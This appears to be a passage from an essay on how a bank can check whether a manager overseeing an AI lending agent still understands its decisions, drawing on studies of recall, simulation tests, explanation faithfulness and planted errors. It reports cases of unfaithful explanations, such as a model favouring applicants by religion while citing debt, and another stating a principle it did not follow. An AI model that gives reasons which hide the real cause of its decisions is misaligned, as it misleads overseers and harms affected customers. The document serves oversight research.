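| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
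| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Apart from asking follow-up questions, the people in the top row worked in nearly the same way as those who had the assistant write everything, yet the two groups' scores differ by 47 percentage points. However, the 86% comes from only two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions might have learned the most anyway.

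### Working with agents

The head of lending supervises an agent, so a comparison between agents and chatbots is more relevant. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web game based on tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Nobody told the students there would be questions afterwards.

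Each student then answered up to 12 questions about their own code. Half tested recall, such as which functions the code contained. The rest tested reasoning about what a given snippet was for or how changing it would affect the website. The agent users had built more accurate websites in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They also rated their own understanding lower, but still preferred the agent.

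The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was questions about how the website would change, which arguably come closest to testing real understanding. Each student got at most three of these, so the exception may be due to chance. If it isn't, the agent group had lost track of what was in their code more than they had lost the ability to reason about it.

Students who reviewed the agent's edits carefully, accepting them file by file, scored 78% on average, compared with 62% for those who accepted edits automatically by typing the next request. The careful reviewers also knew more about web programming at the start, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

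Trials have had mixed results. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) summarises one with 21 participants that found no major differences in comprehension with and without AI, and one with 15 in which an assistant improved performance but not comprehension. In *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of students changing unfamiliar code, AI helped those with a middling grasp of the system to complete tasks, but they still struggled to form an accurate picture of how its parts fitted together. A bank therefore can't infer comprehension from the quality of the finished work.

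The assistants in these experiments were also weaker than the ones people use now. A better agent makes fewer mistakes for its users to learn from. Shen and Tamkin also expect people to learn less when they don't have to write questions.

### AI as a tutor and AI as a substitute

Making AI help cheaper seems to reduce what people learn. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles in three phases, with AI help available only in the second. From the first phase to the last, their reward rate rose by 1.95 if they never had AI, by 1.66 if help was expensive, and by 1.32 if it was cheap. We would expect this order if help replaces practice, but the evidence is weak because the difference between cheap AI and no AI reached only *p* < 0.10 on a one-sided test.

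Results with AI tutors depend on whether the learner or the AI does the exercise. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of the field, describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48%, but in later exams without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. In another trial, 968 people practised communicating with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

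The obvious explanation is that the mathematics students could let the AI do the thinking, while the people practising empathy had to find the words themselves. The review describes this explanation as plausible but not established, because the researchers assigned people to different software and only partly observed how those people divided the thinking with it. The trials also taught very different skills to different kinds of people.

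A bank could test the idea fairly cheaply. For three months, half its lending analysts would see the agent's proposed limit first, as they do now. The others would propose a limit themselves and then have the agent criticise it. If both groups then took the same probe unaided, the bank would learn whether the order matters for credit decisions, which it cannot learn from any of these trials.

### Recall is not understanding

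In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the best-known experiment on memory and AI assistance, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups, who wrote essays with a large language model, a search engine or no tools. Each person wrote in three sessions under the same condition. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the language model wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it.

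The language-model group struggled to quote accurately from their own essays and felt the least ownership of them. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity also showed the weakest connectivity in this group. Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that relying on a language model may harm people's thinking, an effect they call "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that the design needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, since many researchers would accept an 80% chance. Sample size is a more serious concern for the fourth session, which had 18 people. They also say that the original paper contradicts itself about which of the two groups quoted more accurately in that session.

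Their objection to the measure itself matters more to anyone designing a probe. Whether someone can quote one sentence from their essay is weak evidence of whether they understand its argument. Kosmyna and colleagues did ask participants about their arguments, but didn't report the answers. Sentences written by a language model may also be more complex and so harder to quote. People who had used a search engine quoted as well as people who had used no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that any outside help weakens memory.

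People naturally have trouble quoting a sentence they didn't write, but they may still be able to defend its point. A bank would repeat the mistake of testing recall instead of understanding if it asked the head of lending to recite the agent's reason for a cut.

Oertel and colleagues found a way to separate memory from reasoning. Their 35 participants each wrote one short program themselves and another with an AI assistant, and read only the task description for a third. The researchers then put errors into both programs and into a prepared solution to the third task, and asked participants to find them. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written themselves, 80% in the AI-assisted code and 66.9% in the code they had never seen. For each error they found, they also said whether they had noticed it because they remembered the original code. They said so for 59.3% of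 the errors they found in their own code, but only 34.3% of those in the AI-assisted code.

A rough calculation from these averages suggests that memory explains much of the gap:

| | Own code | AI-assisted code |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found from memory | 88.5% × 0.593 = 52.5% | 80% × 0.343 = 27.4% |
| Errors left to find by reasoning | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Errors found by reasoning | 36.0% | 52.6% |
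| Share of those left that participants found | 76% | 72% |

Excluding the errors they remembered, people did almost as well on the AI-assisted code as on their own. This calculation assumes that people know how they spotted each error, and the errors they remembered may have been the easy ones. Still, it suggests that a probe should record how a manager reached each answer as well as whether it was right. The head of lending, who reviews decisions the agent has already made, is probably closest to the participants facing code they had never seen. Those participants also raised more false alarms in that code. Of the errors they marked, 12.7% were not errors, compared with 2.4% in their own code.

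### A probe for the head of lending

None of these experiments tested managers, so the bank would have to adapt the method. Someone outside the lending department, perhaps in internal audit, draws four of the past week's decisions at random: one cut, one increase, one case that the agent referred and one limit that it left alone, since the agent can also go wrong by doing nothing. The examiner then pauses the approval queue without warning and asks the head of lending three questions about each decision, one at each of Endsley's levels, with four possible answers to each question.

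For the customer whose limit fell from $8,000 to $3,000, the questions might be:

| Level | Question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What had changed in her file since the last review? | Her account records |
| Comprehension | Why did the agent cut her limit but not that of another customer who also missed a payment in March? | The bank's policy and test runs of the agent |
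| Projection | If she pays on time next month and her income stays the same, will the agent restore the limit, leave it, cut it again or refer the case? | Next month's log |

The head of lending answers the perception question from memory. For the other two questions, they see the customer's records but not the agent's reason. The projection question is about what will actually happen, so the bank has to wait a month to mark the answer, and must drop the question if the customer's circumstances change. Asking what the agent would have done if the facts had been different is a separate test.

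The questions should cover what the agent decided as well as what the manager did. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and estimated that people made 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. If the bank divides the work similarly, questions about lending policy alone would miss most of what the agent decides. Anthropic also had its AI rate each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by how precise the instructions were. This takes much less effort than a probe, but someone can give precise instructions without understanding what the agent produces.

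### Scoring the answers

A person who knows nothing will still get about three of 12 four-option questions right by guessing. The usual correction subtracts those three from both the score and the maximum:

corrected score = (right answers − right answers expected from guessing) ÷ (questions − right answers expected from guessing)

With nine right answers, this gives (9 − 3) ÷ (12 − 3) = 0.67. A manager who knows eight answers and guesses the other four will, on average, get one guess right, for a total of nine, and 8 ÷ 12 is also 0.67.

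An "I don't know" option is worth adding, since many of the managers Starbuck surveyed chose it when they could. The examiner then deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a "don't know", so that bluffing gains nothing on average. A manager who gets eight right and admits to not knowing four scores eight, and so does one who gets the same eight right, guesses the other four and gets one of them right (9 − 3 × ⅓ = 8).

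The correction assumes that people guess blindly, and an experienced lender won't. General knowledge of credit may be enough to rule out two of the four options. Balepur and colleagues checked for this by having two students answer 12 of their recall questions without seeing the code. The students got 38% right when guessing would have given 50%, so the wording did not give the answers away. The bank could give its questions to experienced lenders who have never worked with the agent. If they average six out of 12, the examiner can put six in the formula in place of three, and the head of lending's score of nine becomes (9 − 6) ÷ (12 − 6) = 0.5. Both scores are useful. The 0.67 reflects everything the manager knows about lending, and the 0.5 is closer to what they know about this agent and these customers.

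With only twelve questions, luck also has a large effect on the score. If a manager could answer three-quarters of all the questions the bank might ask, their score in any one round would typically be off by about 1.5 questions, or 0.17 after the correction for guessing. A fall from nine right answers to seven could easily be due to chance. Combining four rounds, for a total of 48 questions, reduces the typical error to about 0.08. The true error is probably somewhat larger, because someone who misreads a file may get all three questions about it wrong.

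There is no established pass mark. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Lin and others for a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding needed for meaningful oversight, with periodic unaided checks of whether people meet it. They point out that the proposal doesn't specify how to apply the threshold in AI laboratories, and a bank would face the same difficulty. The bank could start by comparing the head of lending's scores with those of the outside lenders and with the head's own earlier scores.

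### Rehearsal, leaks and outside help

If the questions are sent by email, the manager could use a chatbot to answer them, and the test would partly measure the chatbot's understanding. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings, and some of them used it on the quiz itself. The problem stopped only when Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. When testing one manager, it's simpler to have the examiner sit in the room.

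One question can also reveal the answer to another. In a later pilot, participants scrolled through the quiz and worked out answers from code in other questions, so Shen and Tamkin split it across several pages. At the bank, a projection question that mentions the customer's lower income would answer the perception question about what had changed. The head of lending should therefore finish the perception questions before seeing the others, and not go back. A fixed number of errors or wrong decisions can also be a clue. Oertel and colleagues put four errors into some programs and five into others so that participants couldn't stop looking once they had found an expected number.

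Rehearsal is harder to prevent. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and others, with 172 participants each, in which people who offloaded memory work onto a device did better at the task but worse on a surprise memory test afterwards. When people had to offload but knew the test was coming, the harm almost disappeared. An announced probe may therefore measure what managers can learn for a test rather than what they retain from their ordinary work. In their own study, Oertel and colleagues told participants that the topic was code quality and efficiency, and revealed the real purpose only at the end.

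The bank can keep its purpose secret only once. After that, it has to rely on random dates and new cases, so that the only useful preparation is to read the files properly. If managers respond by reading more files, the bank benefits, but their scores will overstate how well managers understand decisions in departments that don't use probes.

### Who writes the answer key

An experimenter can establish where every aircraft in a simulator was, but the true reason for a credit decision is harder to establish. The easiest source is the explanation in the file, which comes from the agent under review. If the examiner copies the answer key from that explanation, a manager can get full marks by repeating it, even if it is wrong.

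AI can still help write the questions. Balepur and colleagues used a language model to produce wrong options and fill in question templates, but they took the right answers to the recall questions from the students' own code and had people check the model's work. The bank can similarly take the answers to its perception questions from account records rather than from the agent's summary of them.

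Two experienced lenders could each write an answer to the comprehension questions from the records and the policy, without seeing the agent's reason or each other's work. The team that tests the agent would rerun the case with the income or the missed payment altered, to find out which caused the cut. Suppose both lenders point to the fall in income, but the agent makes the same cut when the income is restored and leaves the limit alone when the missed payment is removed. "Why was the limit cut?" then has two defensible answers, and the examiner should split it into one question about what justifies the cut under the bank's policy and another about what caused the agent to make it. If nobody can establish the cause, the question about it can't count towards the manager's score, but the examiner should still report that the bank changed a customer's limit for reasons nobody there can explain.

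## Testing comprehension with predictions and changed cases

A manager can answer many questions about a past decision by remembering the file. A prediction about a case the agent has not yet decided is harder to fake, because there is no outcome or written reason to remember. Anyone who understands the rule behind a decision can apply it to different facts, while someone who has only memorised decisions has to guess.

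With predictions, the examiner also doesn't need to find the true reason for a cut. The examiner changes a fact in the file, runs a test copy of the agent, and records the limit it sets as the right answer.

### Forward simulation and the counterfactual test

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed two such tasks. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

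Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, altered the second task by changing the input themselves and asking people to predict the new output. They did this because it was easier to do on a large scale than collecting people's own edits. Later researchers have mostly used this version, the counterfactual test, in which a person predicts what the system would have decided if some fact of the case had been different.

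| Test | What the head of lending sees | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | The file of a customer the agent has not reviewed | Will the agent keep this customer's limit or cut it? |
| Counterfactual test | The file of the customer whose limit fell from $8,000 to $3,000, without the missed payment | Would the agent still have cut her limit? |

A counterfactual explanation tells the person affected by a decision what would have changed it, for example "if your income had been $50,000, we would have kept your limit at $8,000". This sounds similar to testing people with changed cases, but it doesn't test anyone's understanding. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from a 2017 paper by Wachter and others, in which the explanation is an altered input that would have led to a particular different output. Ideally, the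 change is the smallest that would have produced that output.

Mayne and colleagues found that language models are poor judges of what would change their own decisions, so the agent may not be a reliable source of these explanations, which the bank could send to customers and also use to mark the head of lending's predictions. They had seven models make yes-or-no judgements about people's incomes, house prices and heart disease, using every combination of a few facts, so they knew where each model's answer flipped. When they asked for any change that would flip a judgement about income, the models' suggestions worked 97% of the time on average, but the changes were often much larger than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 suggested the largest possible house with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors in 46% of cases. When they asked for the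 smallest change, only 36% of the suggestions about income worked. Newer models may do better, but rerunning the agent takes little compute and avoids the problem.

### The first experiments with people

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two small neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's outputs for new cases, studied the same examples with explanations, and then predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for altered versions of cases, first without explanations of the original outputs and then with them.

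The model was wrong in half of the forward cases, so students who always gave the correct answer instead of predicting the model's answer would score 50%. Half of the alterations left the output unchanged, so always predicting "no change" would also score 50%. Without these precautions, a student could have scored well by judging film reviews sensibly while knowing nothing about the model.

Before they saw any explanations, the students predicted about 70% of outputs correctly in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test. Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME, which lists how much each fact pushed the output up or down, raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points. Showing students the most similar case stored in the model raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by nearly 10 points. However, Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and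 about one would look significant by chance even if no explanation helped.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but there was no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. A bank that asks its managers whether they find the agent's reasons helpful may therefore learn very little about whether the reasons help.

How well people can predict a model also depends on its complexity. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work through simple models by hand and to predict how a small change to the input would affect the output. Participants were less accurate when the model had more operations. The head of lending has to predict what the agent will do from a simplified account of it, and the test measures how reliable that account is.

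### Precision and generality

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the counterfactual test to explanations that language models write in ordinary English. GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect pork belly to be hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it was not. The explanation was sensible but gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

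They measured two properties of an explanation. Suppose it allows a reader to predict the model's output in *n* altered cases. For each case *x*, *h*(*x*) is the reader's prediction and *o*(*x*) is what the model actually does. Precision is the share of predictions that turn out to be right:

precision = (number of cases in which *h*(*x*) = *o*(*x*)) ÷ *n*

Generality measures how varied those cases are. If α(*x*, *x*′) is the similarity of two cases, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical, then:

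generality = 1 − (sum of α(*x*, *x*′) over all pairs of cases) ÷ (number of pairs)

Suppose the agent's reason lets the head of lending predict three altered cases, and the similarities between the pairs are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The average is 0.8, so the generality is 0.2. The reason could have perfect precision and still apply to little more than one kind of customer.

For yes-or-no factual questions, Chen and colleagues recruited online workers who had passed a qualifying test. GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, and those of the older GPT-3.5 about 77%. Both figures are less impressive given that random guessing would yield 50%. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.02). This agrees with Hase and Bansal's result and suggests that training a model to write reasons people like won't necessarily make the model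 easier to predict.

Precision has a drawback as a score for managers because it leaves out cases in which they make no prediction. A head of lending who answers only the eight easiest of 20 cases and gets them all right has a precision of 100%. A colleague who attempts all 20 and gets 15 right has a precision of 75%, but may well understand more. For this reason, Hase and Bansal required an answer to every case. The bank could do the same and record separately how confident the manager was.

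### Whether explanations from newer models help

In the most relevant recent experiment with people, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 participants predicted how GPT-4, an old model, would answer altered yes-or-no questions. When they read its explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a study of this size. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If managers respond in the same way, the agent's written reasons will make them much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate.

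There is better news about newer models, but from tests in which AI systems made the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model judged cases drawn from seven datasets, on matters such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted its answers to similar cases, with and without the explanation. To compare models fairly, they divided each improvement by the largest improvement possible:

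normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, removing about a third of the errors (a normalised gain of 0.0955 ÷ 0.275 = 0.35). The other models' normalised gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 0.36 to 0.32. The unrelated model had no information about how the first had reached its answer, so most of the gain must have come from hearing a reasonable argument for that answer. The remaining difference was small but consistent across model families, which suggests that a model's explanations can contain information about its own decisions that outsiders can't work out.

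Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men when it could have swerved and killed four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but when the men and women were swapped, it swerved and killed the men.

The results for AI predictors may not apply to managers. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations helped AI judges far more than they helped people, by about 15 percentage points on average for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker one. One of the AI judges' predictions matched the human participants' only about 60% of the time.

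Findings also differ on which kind of explanation to show. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found that a model's step-by-step reasoning improved an AI judge's predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer improved them by only 3 to 4. That study used three small models and questions about short passages. In Mayne and colleagues' tests of the Qwen 3 family, explanations written for users helped more than the raw reasoning, possibly because the reasoning was over five times as long. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference. The bank would have to compare both kinds of explanation using its own agent and managers.

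Making explanations more fluent doesn't seem to help much. In Hong and Roth's study of small models, quoting the most influential sentence from the passage in a fixed template raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, while having a language model turn the evidence into a fluent sentence raised it by only about 2.

### Explanations that leave out the real cause

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches how the model reached its output. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that the reasoning a model writes out before it answers is not always faithful, even in models trained to reason at length, although these do better than others.

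Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied a task close to the bank's. They had seven models approve or reject loan applications, and they built an automatic search for facts that affected the decisions without appearing among the stated reasons:

1. A language model reads some of the applications and suggests facts that might matter.
2. For each fact, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the fact and one without.
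3. The model under test decides both versions.
4. The researchers count how often the two decisions differ, and in which direction.
5. Another model checks whether the reasoning cites the fact in the cases where the decisions differ.

In one test with 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, explaining that creditworthiness outweighed the same debt.

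A head of lending who had read those reasons would think debt decided both cases, and would confidently predict that a sentence about religion made no difference. A test of 20 cases probably wouldn't expose the mistake, because an effect of 3.7 points makes a net difference of less than one approval in 20. The bank therefore needs an automatic search over thousands of cases to find hidden causes. It can then use a prediction test to check whether the head of lending understands them.

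### Scoring twenty altered cases

Suppose the examiner prepares 20 altered files, and the head of lending predicts for each one whether the agent would approve the customer's present limit or cut it. The head of lending gets 15 right. The agent approved the present limit in 14 of the 20 cases, so a person who always answered "approve" would have scored 14 without reading the files.

The correction for guessing in question tests can be adapted by putting the score of this simple rule in place of the score expected from guessing:

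gain over baseline = (right predictions − baseline) ÷ (cases − baseline) = (15 − 14) ÷ (20 − 14) = 0.17

A score of 1 means every prediction was right, and 0 means the manager did no better than the simple rule. A manager with 12 right predictions would score −0.33. The calculation has the same form as Mayne and colleagues' normalised gain, but it measures how much the manager improves on the simple rule instead of how much an explanation improves a predictor's performance.

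The examiner should try several simple rules and use the one that scores highest. One rule to include is "The decision stays the same as in the original file", since someone who is unsure may fall back on the decision they have already seen.

With 20 cases, luck would typically raise or lower a manager's score by about two correct answers, or 0.32 after the correction. A result of 0.17 could therefore come from a manager with real understanding or from one with none.

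A more even mix of outcomes would give a better measure of the manager's understanding. Suppose the head of lending correctly predicted 12 of the 14 approvals and three of the six cuts. With ten of each, someone with the same success rates would get between 13 and 14 right on average. Always answering "approve" would score ten, so the gain over baseline would be about 0.36. This gain is higher because the first test contained too few cuts to show how well the manager could predict them, not because the manager has improved. Scores from different quarters are therefore comparable only if the mix is similar, and the examiner should not tell managers what the mix is.

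The examiner could test whether the agent's explanations help by showing its reason for the original decision in half of the cases and hiding it in the rest. A head of lending who predicts equally well either way may not need the reasons or, if the overall score is low, may not be learning anything from them.

### Choosing what to change

Most changes to a file would make poor test questions because a manager could predict the result without understanding how the decision is made. Almost anybody can predict what happens if the examiner raises the customer's income to $300,000, and a $50 increase probably won't change the result.

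A useful change brings the case close enough to the point where the agent's decision flips that predicting the decision takes some thought. Suppose the customer's income has fallen from $60,000 to $40,000. The examiner reruns her file at $42,000, $44,000 and so on, and finds that the agent keeps her $8,000 limit from $50,000 upwards. Test cases at $46,000 and $54,000 would show whether the head of lending knows roughly where the threshold is. A correct answer at $49,900 would mostly be luck.

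The change should also be material, meaning that the fact could reasonably affect the decision under the bank's policy or is known to affect the agent. The test should also include a few changes that make no difference, because people can believe the agent follows rules it doesn't have. Without explanations, Mayne and colleagues' AI predictors wrongly expected a different answer in 17% to 39% of the cases in which the model's answer stayed the same.

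Plausible changes are hard to produce. Hase and Bansal's program turned one review into a description of a film "vibrant with devoid events", a phrase no critic would write. At the bank, an examiner who doubles a customer's income but keeps her on parental leave may create a file unlike any the agent has handled. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing real records that differed in at most two facts. A bank with hundreds of thousands of customers could do the same, though it would first have to remove names and other identifying details.

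Changing only one fact at a time can miss how facts work together. Suppose the examiner reruns the customer's file in all four combinations:

| | Missed the March payment | Paid in March |
|---|---|---|
| Income down by a third | Cut | Keep |
| Income steady | Keep | Keep |

The agent cuts a customer's credit limit only when her income has fallen and she has not paid on time. A head of lending who thinks the fall in income is enough will still predict correctly what happens when income is steady. The mistake appears only when a customer's income has fallen but she has paid on time.

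Scores depend heavily on the method of changing cases. Before seeing any explanations, Hong and Roth's participants predicted 82% of answers correctly when the researchers had swapped a word such as "all" for "some", but only 36% when they had reversed an assumption behind the question. The bank should therefore use the same method every quarter.

### Agents that vary and decisions that happen once

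Language models can give different answers to the same question. If the agent cuts a customer's limit in six runs out of ten, even a manager who understands the agent perfectly will often predict the wrong outcome. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who always knew a model's most likely answer would have a normalised gain of 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B, instead of 1.

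The examiner can run each altered case ten times and mark the manager's prediction against the most common result. Cases where the results split almost evenly should not count towards the score, but the bank ought to look into them, because those customers' limits depend partly on chance. The head of lending should know that this happens, but is unlikely to learn it from the agent's reasons, since Mayne and colleagues never found this kind of uncertainty mentioned in a model's explanations.

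One-off strategic decisions are a more serious difficulty. The bank's board might ask an AI system whether to stop offering credit cards to students. There are no similar past cases to use in a test, and the output is a long memo instead of a yes or no. The examiner could change an assumption, such as the cost of borrowing, and ask a director to predict the new memo, but the prediction would be hard to score because two people could describe the same recommendation in very different words.

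Chen and colleagues left open-ended outputs to future work, but suggested mixing the system's real output with several fakes and asking the person to pick out the real one. For the student cards, a director would read four short memos and choose the one the system wrote after the change. The fakes would have to be carefully written so that style didn't give them away. None of the experiments described here tested anything like a strategic decision, and a few altered memos would be too few for the examiner to learn much about the director. It may be more useful to ask the director to explain the recommendation and say what evidence would overturn it.

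### Right predictions without the right reasons

A manager can also predict the agent correctly without understanding it. An experienced lender may decide what they would do and assume the agent will do the same. This works whenever the agent behaves like a sensible lender, which is presumably most of the time.

AI predictors seem to take this shortcut. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how other models would classify texts. The other model was wrong in half of the cases, so always giving the correct answer would score 50%. Yet without explanations or examples of the other model's behaviour, the predictors scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the models they were predicting. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

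Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the cases that the model gets wrong, because these reveal more about that particular model. The bank could have two outside lenders decide the 20 altered cases first. Suppose they agree with the agent on 12 and disagree on eight, and the head of lending's 15 correct predictions cover all 12 of the first group but only three of the second. That manager knows a lot about lending, but predicted the agent's decisions no better than a coin toss where it differed from the outside lenders.

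Managers with long experience of the agent may learn a different shortcut. After approving thousands of its decisions, the head of lending may notice that it often cuts the limits of self-employed customers, and predict those cuts correctly. But the agent may be reacting to irregular deposits, which self-employed people tend to have. The examiner can tell the two explanations apart by adding cases with a self-employed customer who receives the same amount every month and a salaried customer whose commission varies. If the manager writes a one-sentence reason beside each prediction, the examiner can more easily decide which of these cases to add.

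### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Even a manager who predicts the agent well, and for the right reasons, may not notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments about the prices of New York apartments, in which 3,800 people took part. A model estimated each price using two facts or eight. Some people could see its formula, while others saw only its estimates. The estimates were the same in every version for all but one apartment, so any difference in how people behaved came from how the researchers presented the model.

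In the first experiment, people predicted what the model would estimate for each of 12 apartments, saw its estimate, and then gave their own. Those who could see the two-fact model's formula predicted its estimates best, as the researchers had expected. But they followed the model's estimates no more closely than people who had an eight-fact model with its formula hidden, even though following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

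The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the model's estimate was much too high. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to spot the error, yet they corrected the estimate less than those who couldn't see the formula. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result. The researchers had invented the three-bathroom apartment, and the effect was less consistent for a real one with two bathrooms.

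Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people shown the formula had too much to take in and so overlooked the odd layout. When the researchers added a note to flag an unusual apartment, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who could see the formula also corrected mistakes better when they had estimated the prices themselves before seeing the model.

The participants were members of the public, and an experienced lender might be more likely to notice an unusual file. Still, the results give the bank a reason to mark unusual files and another reason to have its lenders set some limits themselves first. The bank should also score how well lenders predict the agent separately from how well they catch its errors.

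## Planting errors and counting overrides

An examiner can test whether a manager notices the agent's mistakes by planting known errors in the work the manager reviews. In ordinary work nobody knows how many mistakes there were, so a head of lending who catches five in a month might have caught nearly all of them or hardly any. If the examiner plants ten errors and the manager catches five of them, the examiner knows the manager caught half.

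### Threat image projection

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of luggage all day and almost never see a bomb. Threat image projection (TIP) merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports the threat, and then reveals that it was fictional. Many countries require TIP. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test if they find too few of these threats.

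The score means little if the fictional threats look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of its TIP images. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was only 8% for threats projected onto a bag instead of onto loose items in a tray. Screeners at this airport normally found 88% of the projected threats, but they may have found some of them by noticing the flaw. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners elsewhere, so a good TIP score does not guarantee that a screener will find real weapons.

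An examiner at the bank who typed a wrong limit into a file would have a similar problem, since lenders would soon learn to recognise the examiner's style. Letting a test copy of the agent make the mistake would be better. For the customer on parental leave, the examiner could remove the note about her leave, run the copy, and put the note back before the file reaches the head of lending. The reasoning would then be the agent's own, with one important fact missing.

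### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same effect with road hazards, baggage and mammograms. The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched for 78 illegal items. They missed 8% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

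A head of lending may therefore get worse at noticing the agent's mistakes because the agent makes fewer of them. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention for missed rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the image they had not looked at.

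Planting targets worked better. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in displays that always contained a T and pointed it out afterwards. In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. Planting only one of the letters made them better at finding that letter but not the other. So if the bank plants only misread incomes, its lenders will probably learn to look for misread incomes.

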